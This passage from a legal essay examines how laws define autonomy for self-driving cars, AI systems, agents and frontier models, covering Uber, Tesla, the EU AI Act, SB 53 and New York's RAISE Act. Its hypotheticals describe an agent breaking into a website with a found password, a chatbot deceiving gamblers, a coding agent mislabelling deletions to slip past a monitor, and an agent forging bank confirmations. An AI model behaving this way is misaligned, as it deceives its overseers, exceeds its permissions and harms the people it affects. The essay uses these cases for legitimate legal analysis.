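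Real systems will seldom be this similar, because a manufacturer that lets people look away has to put more work into those ten seconds. A system's level also depends on more than what the company calls it, since design documents and test records could show that the company had not built what it described. But a company that wants the lower level can usually get it honestly by asking more of the driver.

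In Nevada, a car's level of automation affects both the rules for testing it and who legally counts as its driver. Before testing a car at level 3 or above on the highway, a company must provide $5 million in insurance, a deposit or a bond. It must then report within ten business days any test crash that injures someone or does more than $750 of damage. These requirements do not apply to level 2 cars. For the purposes of traffic law, the 2017 act defines the driver at level 3 as whoever switches the system on. At levels 4 and 5, an owner who switches it on is the driver, and can be even while asleep on the back seat, but an ordinary passenger who switches it on is not.

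### Uber's sixteen cars

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in Volvos that it advertised as self-driving, each with an employee ready to take over. The same day, according to Reuters' *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016), the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to "cease the operations" until it had a testing permit.

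Uber refused to comply with California's rules, maintaining that they were for fully autonomous cars and that its own technology was more like the driver assistance people could already buy (Reed, 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*). California's definition was close to Nevada's of 2013 and depended on the capability to drive without a human's active control or monitoring. Uber's cars needed monitoring, so on Uber's reading they lacked that capability.

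The argument that supervision takes a car outside the definition is a respectable reading of the words, but it can't be what the legislature wanted. Every driverless car under test needs somebody to watch it, or there would be no reason to test it, and California's testing rules required a trained driver in the seat. If supervision took a car outside the definition, nobody testing with a driver would have needed the permit the state had created for them. Under SAE International's standard, a system designed for level 4 remains at level 4 during road tests, and it is incorrect to call it level 2 because a test driver is supervising.

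Uber resisted for a week. The state's attorney general threatened to sue, and on 21 December the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Schneider (2016) reports in *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* that the official reason was that the cars were not marked as test vehicles. The question of what "autonomous" meant never reached a judge.

The permit would not have been hard to get. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* reports that the department's director had offered to help personally, and that approval could take as little as three days. Uber objected to the conditions that came with the permit. Holders had to report crashes and every time the driver took manual control, and the state published the reports. Those reports are about the only way for an outsider to see how much a supposedly self-driving car depends on its supervisor.

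Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where it needed no such permit. In March 2018 one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment. A California permit might not have saved Herzberg, since its requirements were mostly about insurance and reporting, and Uber had obtained one in March 2017. The case shows that when a company's software drives and its employee supervises, criminal responsibility can fall on the employee.

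### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla has made Uber's argument with much more success. Its Autopilot steers and controls speed, mainly on highways. The more advanced Full Self-Driving also handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights. Tesla requires the driver to supervise both and classes both as level 2. Its lawyers wrote to California's regulators in 2020 that neither was an autonomous system. So California did not require Tesla's customers to hold testing permits, or Tesla to report how often they took over from the system.

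Uber needed a permit for 16 cars with trained employees at the wheel, while Tesla sold software for the same kind of driving to untrained members of the public. Under SAE International's approach, the two cases differ because Uber was testing a system designed to work without a driver, while Tesla's product was designed to be used with one. But Tesla has also said for years that it intends to remove the driver, and it improves the software with data from its customers' cars. Those customers could be described as unpaid test drivers for a level 4 system, which would make them a lot like Uber's employees.

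California instead challenged the names Tesla used. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the California DMV announced on 16 December 2025 that it was adopting an administrative law judge's finding that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. According to Electrek (2026), the judge placed the naming in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla had argued that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing first.

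Tesla took the offer. It had already begun clarifying that Full Self-Driving needs supervision, and it now stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not impose a suspension.

This helped buyers by giving them a better idea of what they are getting. But the case was about advertising, so Tesla could leave the software as it was. If anything, the outcome confirmed Tesla's classification. The department had objected that the names promised more than driver assistance, and Tesla resolved this by saying more clearly that it sold driver assistance. Tesla did not obtain a permit or file takeover reports as a result.

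Other rules did apply to Tesla. Since June 2021 the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon after its driver looked away to find his dropped phone. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, who had admitted his own fault. The jurors evidently thought that the driver's duty to supervise the car, on which Tesla had relied, did not clear the company of all blame.

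### The British answer

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle in advance who is legally responsible for the driving. It follows recommendations from the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission.

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker designed or adapted it with the intention that some feature would let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment, rather than a person, controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. The only state of mind the test considers is the maker's intention. Ministers must also draw up safety principles that aim for at least the level of careful and competent human drivers. The British Act thus uses people to judge how well the machine drives, whereas Nevada in 2011 used them to define what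 the machine was.

If a vehicle passes, the government can authorise it, and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", becomes answerable for how it drives. A person sitting at the controls while the feature is on is a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for offences arising from the way the car drives itself. She is still responsible for matters such as insurance, and she must take over if the car signals her to and gives her enough time. Some authorised vehicles will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator must oversee their journeys.

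Suppose a woman is answering emails when her authorised car misreads a 30 mph sign and drives through a town at 40. She would be guilty of speeding in an ordinary car, but here she has committed no offence. The regulator can instead fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or suspend the authorisation. If the car had signalled her to take over and she had kept typing until the time to respond ran out, she would have lost her immunity and would be legally responsible as a driver again.

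The company does not take on all of the driver's criminal liability, however, and faces regulatory penalties for the speeding rather than a conviction. It commits a crime if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information or withholds what it should have disclosed, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. If its engineers had known about the misread signs and left them out of the safety case, the company and the responsible managers could be prosecuted. This division seems sensible, because careless driving by a company would be hard to define, while courts know how to deal with a company that hides a defect. The drawback is that when an honest company's car kills somebody, it is possible that neither the company nor anyone else has committed a crime.

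None of this was fully in force when the government set out its timetable in 2025. It aimed to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

### Keeping a human in charge

A company can escape a definition that never mentions minds by making a human responsible for watching, without a theory of machine understanding. Uber tried this and failed because the state could see that the supervisor was part of a test, while Tesla succeeded because the supervisor was a customer. The British Act leaves a similar way out. A feature designed for constant monitoring is not designed to travel autonomously, so its maker avoids the duties of an authorised entity and the driver has no immunity. But the Act discourages this by making it a crime to market such a feature in a way likely to confuse people about whether they have to watch the road.

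If the driver really watches, it is reasonable to require less of the manufacturer under a supervision test, but otherwise the test may let the manufacturer escape responsibility. People find it hard to pay attention to a machine that rarely needs them, and this gets harder as the software improves. A level 2 system that makes a serious mistake once in ten thousand miles may get less real supervision than one that makes a mistake every ten miles, although the manual gives the driver the same instruction in both cases.

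The Technology Law and Policy Clinic at the University of Washington considered the possibility that manufacturers would call their cars non-autonomous because they need monitoring most of the time, while expecting customers to let the cars drive themselves on the freeway. It proposed covering any car that can drive without active physical control or monitoring "for any duration of time". This would close the loophole, but it would also bring back the problem Nevada had in 2011, because a car with good cruise control and lane keeping can drive itself for a few seconds.

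A better remedy may be to make fewer legal duties depend on whether a system counts as driver assistance or automated driving. The federal crash-reporting order covers both, so a manufacturer gains much less under it by insisting that its customer was driving.

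## General AI laws and technical standards

A general AI law has to define AI itself because it covers systems as different as spam filters, medical software and AI agents, whereas a traffic code can define only self-driving cars. The most influential definition is in Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It refers to autonomy in the engineers' sense of the word.

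The European Parliament had chosen that sense years earlier, in its February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) points out that the resolution began with a reference to *Frankenstein*. Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control. It called this autonomy "of a purely technological nature" and said its degree depended on how the designers had built the robot to interact with its surroundings.

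Most of the Act's wording comes from the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, and added that such systems have varying levels of autonomy. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, relied on a list of programming techniques instead, and the EU's institutions spent the next two years proposing rival definitions. Meanwhile, the OECD revised its definition so that humans no longer have to define the objectives, which may be "explicit or implicit". The final Act closely follows this revised version, which *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) quotes in a survey of official definitions.

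### The seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

| Element | How the Commission reads it |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | It runs on hardware and software, which can include quantum computers and even biological systems that compute |
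| Varying levels of autonomy | It has some reasonable degree of independence from human involvement |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Optional: a system may go on learning in use but need not |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | It has goals that developers wrote in, or that people can deduce from its behaviour |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Its developers used machine learning, or methods based on logic and encoded knowledge |
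| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | A recommendation becomes a decision if it takes effect automatically |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | It affects objects, data or other software |

The autonomy element of the AI Act's definition excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs someone to type in every input still qualifies, as long as nobody specifies the exact output, so an app that translates a menu is autonomous enough. The British Ministry of Defence used a stricter definition, under which a combat drone was not autonomous.

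The EU AI Act's test for autonomy is mainly about capability. It depends on how the makers designed the system to operate, so a company cannot avoid the Act by having an employee monitor the system. Uber tried to avoid California's autonomous vehicle rules this way, by pointing to its test drivers. Supervision matters at a later stage, when the European Commission expects the developer to consider the system's level of autonomy in planning human oversight.

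The Commission treats "objectives" much as an instrumentalist philosopher would, although the word sounds more like a mental term. Developers may state an objective explicitly, for example as a score the system should maximise. If they don't, an observer can infer it from the system's behaviour. The Act distinguishes these objectives from the "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider (the company responsible for the system) has in mind, so the provider's intention is the only one that matters here.

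Inference is therefore the main criterion that separates AI from other software, and a definition without such a criterion can be far too broad. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* collected one hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies in 2025. It found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator, and that another third had no definition. A sundial fits such wording because it takes an input, sunlight, and produces an output, the time, for a purpose that its maker had in mind.

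Weitzel's figures need some care because his collection includes national strategies and international agreements as well as binding laws, and a vague phrase does less damage in a strategy than in a statute. He also relies on his own judgment that the wording would cover a sundial, and a court would probably find a way to avoid that result. Still, his figures are evidence that definitions of AI have more often been too broad than too demanding.

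### What the inference test leaves out

According to recital 12 of the Act, the definition should not cover systems that run only on rules written by people. The Commission adds several kinds of software to the list of exclusions:

- ordinary databases and spreadsheets, and programs that only describe or display data
- programs that speed up or approximate well-established mathematical methods, including some that use machine learning to do it
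- simple predictors, such as one that always forecasts last week's average temperature
- programs that use classical heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula

The chess example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. A few pages earlier, the Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, and such a chess program works by searching. The Commission is evidently trying to exclude old and familiar software. It even suggests that many years of established use can be a sign that a method is only basic data processing, although a method's age is a poor guide to its risk.

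Suppose two banks use software to decide who gets a loan. The first uses logistic regression, a statistical method that weighs factors such as income and missed payments. The second uses a neural network, and the two banks refuse nearly the same people. The second bank's software is an AI system under the EU AI Act, which treats it as high-risk because it assesses creditworthiness. The first bank could argue that the Act doesn't cover its software, since the Commission names logistic regression as a well-established method. The argument might fail, because that passage is about improving mathematical optimisation and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. If it succeeded, the first bank would avoid the Act's testing and documentation duties, but not the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions.

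Simple software can do a great deal of harm. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used little more than averaged annual incomes to unlawfully demand money from welfare recipients. The Commission would probably class that calculation as basic data processing.

The definition doesn't exclude any of these systems for lacking a mind. The Commission comes closest to a mental standard when it suggests that a program may be excluded if it only tunes its own computing performance and doesn't adjust its decision-making "in an intelligent way". It doesn't explain "intelligent", but in its examples, such as software that allocates satellite bandwidth, exclusion depends on what the program adjusts, not on whether it understands anything.

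The Act can set such a low threshold because meeting the definition usually creates no duties for a company. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Duties depend on what people use a system for, with separate rules for the largest general-purpose models.

### Agents and manipulation

The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, think the omission was deliberate, because legislators wanted a definition that would not need updating whenever the technology changed. They find that an AI agent satisfies every element of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The legal duties that apply to an agent then depend on where it operates, what it does to the outside world, and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while a customer service agent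 built on the same model may only have to make clear that it is a machine.

The booking agent from the earlier example is therefore an AI system, but probably not a high-risk one, because booking hotel rooms is not on the list of high-risk uses. This classification is a more serious problem than the missing definition, because an agent with a harmless purpose can still break into a website, as the booking agent did. Osmond and Jego object that the Act classifies a system by a purpose fixed in advance, while an agent works out its own steps.

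Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent on the EU AI Act's high-risk list cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. They add that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

Intention comes up more directly in Article 5(1)(a), which bans certain kinds of manipulation. The Commission's 2021 draft covered subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour, so a regulator would have had to show someone's intent. The final text covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

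Suppose a betting company's chatbot learns by trial and error to keep customers playing. It starts telling them, falsely, that their luck is statistically about to change, because people bet more when they are told this. Some of them lose their savings. No employee wrote the message or knew about it. Under the 2021 wording, the company could say that it never set out to distort anyone's choices. The final wording requires only the effect, so nobody has to decide whether the chatbot "meant" to deceive.

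Intention still matters to some extent, however. Apart from subliminal techniques, the ban covers only "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, so the company might reply that a technique nobody planned had no purpose. This reply is weaker because, under Recital 29, the provider need not have intended to cause significant harm. But intending harm is not quite the same as adopting a technique on purpose, and a court may have to decide whether the software itself can have a purpose.

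### Likeness to people

Other countries define AI by comparison with human beings, which used to be the usual approach among policymakers. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020) surveyed AI researchers and reviewed published policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does technically, while the policy documents tended to compare machines with human thinking and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues worried that such comparisons suit hypothetical future machines best and could distract regulators from those already in use. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates the AI Act and the spread of the OECD's wording. It also examined how people phrase definitions, not how courts apply them.

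The American definition of 2018 lists five kinds of AI: systems that work without significant human oversight, systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception or planning, systems "designed to think or act like a human", techniques that approximate a cognitive task, and systems that act rationally. Adams and colleagues see this as a choice of comprehensiveness over precision. The Department of Defense needed a common vocabulary for planning and buying AI, and Congress wanted to mark the technology as strategically important.

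Much newer laws in South Korea and Japan still compare AI with people. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, including learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and the understanding of language. Japan's 2025 act on promoting AI covers technology for functions that substitute for human abilities such as cognition, inference and judgment.

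If a judge took these words literally, they would be genuineness tests. A company might argue in Seoul that its chatbot only predicts text and understands no language, so it is not artificial intelligence and falls outside the act. That argument should fail, because the act also requires companies to tell users about generative AI and label its output, and those duties would be empty if no existing chatbot counted as AI. The act's separate definition of an "AI system" resembles the OECD's and includes varying levels of autonomy. A judge who wanted to give effect to the whole law would read "understanding of language" as a description of what the software can do.

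The Japanese wording is easier to interpret, because one thing can substitute for another without working the same way inside, as a calculator does for mental arithmetic. The question of whether AI must genuinely understand may never reach a court, since the Japanese act mainly promotes AI and sets no penalties for companies.

The American text follows its phrase about thinking or acting like a human with "including cognitive architectures and neural networks". Both existed in 2018, so Congress must have believed that existing software could qualify. A system also needs to meet only one of the five descriptions, so a contractor that proved its software did not think would still have to show that it could not learn from data.

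American judges must now decide largely for themselves what unclear statutes mean, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to government agencies' interpretations. Adams and colleagues think this makes precise drafting more important. A judge may one day take "think" literally, but that seems unlikely while the rest of the sentence it appears in suggests a different meaning.

### A standard that hardly anything meets

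ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a technical standard from the two main international standards bodies, gives the strictest official definition of autonomy in this field. It calls a system autonomous if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" "without external intervention ...". A system that only "functions without human intervention" under specified conditions is automated, and one that operates under external constraint is "heteronomous".

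Under this standard, a robotaxi that drives all day with nobody at the wheel is automated, not autonomous. It picks its own route, but passengers choose where it goes and the company decides which city it works in. The booking agent is automated too. It changed its method when the hotel's website had nothing cheap enough, but it kept the goal the woman had given it. It would be autonomous only if it could decide by itself to pursue a different goal, such as trading shares with her holiday money.

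Nannini and colleagues dismiss autonomy in this sense as "the domain of science fiction", perhaps too quickly. Some agents keep their instructions in a file that they can edit, and an agent that rewrote the file without anybody noticing would arguably have modified its goal. That depends largely on whether its goal is the instructions in the file or what the user originally wanted.

The ISO/IEC definition partly resembles the philosophical sense of autonomy, which *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) describes as the ability to decide one's goal of action. But the ISO/IEC definition is still a capability test, because it doesn't require understanding. ISO/IEC notes that "knowledge" in AI does not imply "the cognitive act of understanding", and that words such as "intelligence" are not meant to make machines sound human.

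Other engineers use "autonomy" differently. A German glossary, bidt's *Autonomous systems*, notes that the ISO/IEC wording contradicts several definitions under which people set the goals in advance. ISO's draft vocabulary for robotics defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks, based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A warehouse robot could therefore be autonomous under the robotics definition but only automated under the ISO/IEC one. The national standards body, BSI (2024), defines autonomy in British aviation as a scale of human oversight and control.

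The strict definition of autonomy does little harm within ISO/IEC 22989, because a system doesn't need to be autonomous to count as AI. Under the standard, AI systems have varying levels of "automation", and an AI agent is an "automated entity" that takes actions to achieve its goals. The definition becomes risky when it is used for another purpose. If a hospital's purchasing rules required extra safety checks for "autonomous systems as defined in ISO/IEC 22989", the checks would apply to almost nothing. If a court read the same definition into the AI Act's "varying levels of autonomy", the Act would cover hardly any systems. The European Commission cites the standard's definition of inference in its guidelines but doesn't use its definition of autonomy.

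The definition may remain in use for some time. A draft amendment from ISO/IEC (2025) adds entries such as "large language model" and "prompt" but does not replace the entry for autonomy.

A definition can also fail by making safety a condition of autonomy. The EU's new machinery regulation, as bidt quotes it, defines autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which all essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement. Under a literal reading, a driverless tractor stops being autonomous when its obstacle detection fails, which is when rules for autonomous machinery matter most. The tractor would still be machinery, so the regulation's general requirements would continue to apply.

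### Grading agents

Because agents differ so much, several researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for them, as engineers did for cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the best known of the recent scales, which grades an agent by its user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs everything. At the next three levels, the user is a collaborator who shares the work, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice and preferences, then an approver whom it asks only about specified risky steps. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can do little except watch.

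Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. They acknowledge in a footnote that some deny machines can have "true intention", and they use "intention" to mean any impetus to act. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their autonomy levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

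Other scales measure different things. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the automation levels for cars to a company's computer systems. It replaces a car's ability to stop safely with a system's ability to return to an earlier stable state. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) looks at who has authority over a task. An older proposal, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), grades autonomy as a capability, up to systems that modify or copy themselves.

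| Scale | What it grades | The booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | How far its makers designed it to work without its user | Fairly high, since the woman only approves the payment |
| *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* | How critical the acts are that it may perform without continuous supervision | Perhaps level 3, which covers acts of low or moderate criticality |
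| *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* | Who carries out, divides up and starts tasks, and who can change how the work is shared | Probably in the middle, since it plans and acts but the woman starts the task |
| *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* | Whether it can adapt, cooperate or modify itself | It depends on how the agent works inside |

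Nobody would have foreseen the login from these grades. A level 3 system on the second scale is supposed to refer a problem to a person when it leaves its permitted domain, and the booking agent didn't. Like the levels for cars, these scales mostly describe what the designers intended. The second scale also relies on returning to an earlier state, which can restore a company's own database but can't undo a break-in at somebody else's.

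Feng and colleagues' scale would need another change before a legislature could use it. They define a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". An agent that asks another AI program for permission at every step would therefore rank as having low autonomy, even though no person is supervising it. A legal test of supervision has to require a human supervisor, or two programs could pass it by approving each other's work.

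Human supervisors may not know what their role demands. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study in which some users of agents misunderstood when they needed to take over. A certificate that called those users "approvers" would have misrepresented how much control they had. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue such certificates and that evaluators test agents together with users, which would help.

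### Cognitive words in official guidance

Osmond and Jego reject the idea of levels altogether. They argue that software is an agent because it has a loop, which is either present or absent. In this loop, the model produces text, a surrounding program reads the text as a command and carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the task ends. They are right about what separates an agent from a chatbot, but that doesn't make levels a fallacy, because designers can still decide how often a person must confirm a command before it runs, which is a matter of degree.

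Osmond and Jego compared eleven definitions with the technical documentation of six AI developers. Their main finding is that official descriptions often credit agents with human faculties. The government of New South Wales, for instance, describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act", and New Zealand's guidance attributes "agency" to them. Osmond and Jego fear that such language will lead regulators to examine a machine's supposed judgment instead of its access controls and software permissions.

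The evidence for this is thin. The eleven sources include an academic working paper and a bank's press release. Osmond and Jego don't report a procedure for deciding which words count as cognitive, or give a case in which a regulator was misled. Their proposed definition describes an agent as "perceiving context, planning" and adapting its behaviour, so they evidently found these words hard to avoid too. Most of the documents are guidance, so their use of "reasoning" to describe a system's output doesn't exclude that system from a legal duty.

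The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, reserves the term "agentic AI" for software that coordinates several agents, and a European Commission report uses the term in much the same way. A law that copied this definition would exclude agents that work alone, such as the booking agent. Osmond and Jego object that a single model with the right tools can do just as much damage.

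For Singapore, Osmond and Jego rely on a general framework from 2020, which describes AI as simulating human traits. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI that is much closer to what they recommend. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve the next step. It also warns that people tend to trust a system too much after it has worked well for a while. A company following this advice would have to decide beforehand whether its booking agent may use a password it finds on the open web, and an inspector could check that decision in the agent's settings.

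## Laws on frontier models

Since 2025, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply only to frontier models. Some of the wording makes these models sound human, such as references to a model using "deceptive techniques" against the company that built it or "evading the control" of its user. In ordinary speech, a person who deceives somebody intends to create a false belief. A company might therefore argue that software without intentions cannot deceive anyone, so the deception clause never applies to it. Whether that argument would work depends on the exact wording.

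### Which models California covers

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines an AI model much as the OECD defines an AI system, and nearly any modern AI would qualify. The law narrows its scope to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.

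Every developer of such a model must publish some basic information about it and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Only these large developers face the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

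A large developer therefore partly writes its own rules. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own framework required. Those safeguards were supposed to stop a model with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively or hiding its abilities. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it is practicable in Schuett's sense because a developer can count operations without testing the model or examining its mind. The California Legislature knew that the measure was rough, and noted in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

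### Evasion and deception

The main term in SB 53, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

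The act doesn't define "evading". The word can imply awareness, as when a burglar evades the police, but biologists also use it for viruses, which evade the immune system without intending to. A model that copies itself to a server its developer can't reach has evaded the developer's control in this second sense, and the clause seems to require only that.

This vocabulary is older than SB 53. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The dangers it listed included a model that could escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but both the number and the wording remain in use.

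Deception is harder to explain away than evasion. The California Legislature's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has placed on it, and the words "to subvert" suggest a purpose. Suppose a monitoring program flags every file that a coding agent deletes, and the agent has learned to record its deletions as "routine maintenance" because it scored higher in training when it finished without a flag. The developer could say that the agent has merely learned which label scores best and isn't trying to subvert anything.

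I doubt a judge would accept this.

The label misleads whoever reads the log, whatever goes on inside the agent. Under the act, a model can have "implicit objectives", so a court could infer the purpose from the behaviour. Courts must also interpret the act liberally in light of its purposes, and if the clause covered only conscious liars, it might never apply. The same argument applies to South Korea's "understanding of language".

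The only mental states that matter under SB 53 are the developer's. For example, a false statement about catastrophic risk does not violate the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

### Putting a human in the model's place

The clause on murder, assault, extortion and theft covers conduct that would be one of these crimes if a human had committed it. Suppose a shipping company lets an agent built on a frontier model manage its cash. When the company runs short, the agent emails several banks in the names of customers, confirming orders that don't exist. Nobody at the company reads the emails. The banks lend $1.2 billion against the orders, then lose the money when the company collapses.

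A court would first identify the conduct, here sending the false confirmations and obtaining the loans, and check that no human had meaningfully overseen it. It would then imagine a human in the agent's place, such as an employee with the same instructions and access to the company's files, and look for an offence that fits what this employee did. Theft by false pretense fits well, and the clause names it.

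The difficulty is that the employee's guilt depends on his state of mind. In California, theft by false pretense requires the thief to know the statement was false and to intend to deceive the owner. Murder generally requires intent to kill or a conscious disregard for life. If the employee honestly believed in the orders, he committed no theft, and SB 53 gives no guidance on what he believed.

A court could treat the employee as having no beliefs or intentions, reasoning that the model has none. But then no conduct would amount to theft or murder, and this part of the clause would be useless. The court could instead assume whatever state of mind the offence requires, but the clause would then cover far too much. If a model miscalculated doses at a hospital and 60 patients died, the court would have to treat the error as murder, although a doctor who made the same mistake would not be a murderer.

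On the best reading, the court should infer the employee's state of mind from the circumstances, as juries do with real defendants. The agent had the order book, which contained no such orders, and it signed the emails with other people's names. A human who did that would almost certainly have known the orders were false. In the hospital case, nothing suggests that a human would have noticed the mistake. This reading separates the two cases sensibly, but it depends on good records of the information the model had.

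It also doesn't specify how much the imaginary human can read. A model can read ten thousand contracts in a few minutes. If one of them shows that a payment is fraudulent, a human who could read that fast would have known, but an ordinary employee would probably have missed it.

SB 53 avoids the problem for cyberattacks by listing them separately, without comparing the conduct to a human's. This helps because computer crimes often depend on whether the intruder knew he had no permission. The act's whistleblower provisions repeat the clause with the slightly shorter phrase "if committed by a human", which doesn't seem to change the meaning.

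### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed its own law in June 2025 with a much broader as-if test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human committed it. The test applied to any crime in the state's penal law "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence".

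That phrase describes the offence, so nobody would have had to show that the model intended anything. The drafters also left the hypothetical human's state of mind unspecified, but they reduced this problem by including gross negligence, for which a court wouldn't need to assume intent or awareness of the risk. If the hospital's doses had been a hundred times too high, a doctor who failed to notice might be guilty of criminally negligent homicide in New York. The first RAISE Act could have covered that case if enough patients had died. California's as-if clause probably would not, because its list of crimes includes murder but not manslaughter.

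The governor signed this version in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the whole article. The new definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), copy California's almost word for word, including the four named crimes, and no longer mention intent, recklessness or negligence. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

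Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that uses a similar idea of catastrophic risk. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, highlights the law's main addition, an annual third-party audit of whether a company has followed its own framework. The law's definition of a critical safety incident also includes deceptive techniques, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

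### The European route

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the provider's revenue. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception.

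The Commission can also designate a model that falls below this figure, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. These include the model's size, its number of users, and its capabilities, among them its "level of autonomy". A model that can work for days without help is more likely to qualify, but a less autonomous one can still qualify because of its reach or other abilities.

Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control, which the code describes as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An inspector can check this by testing whether the off switch works. The code mentions deception and power-seeking only as possible sources of the risk.

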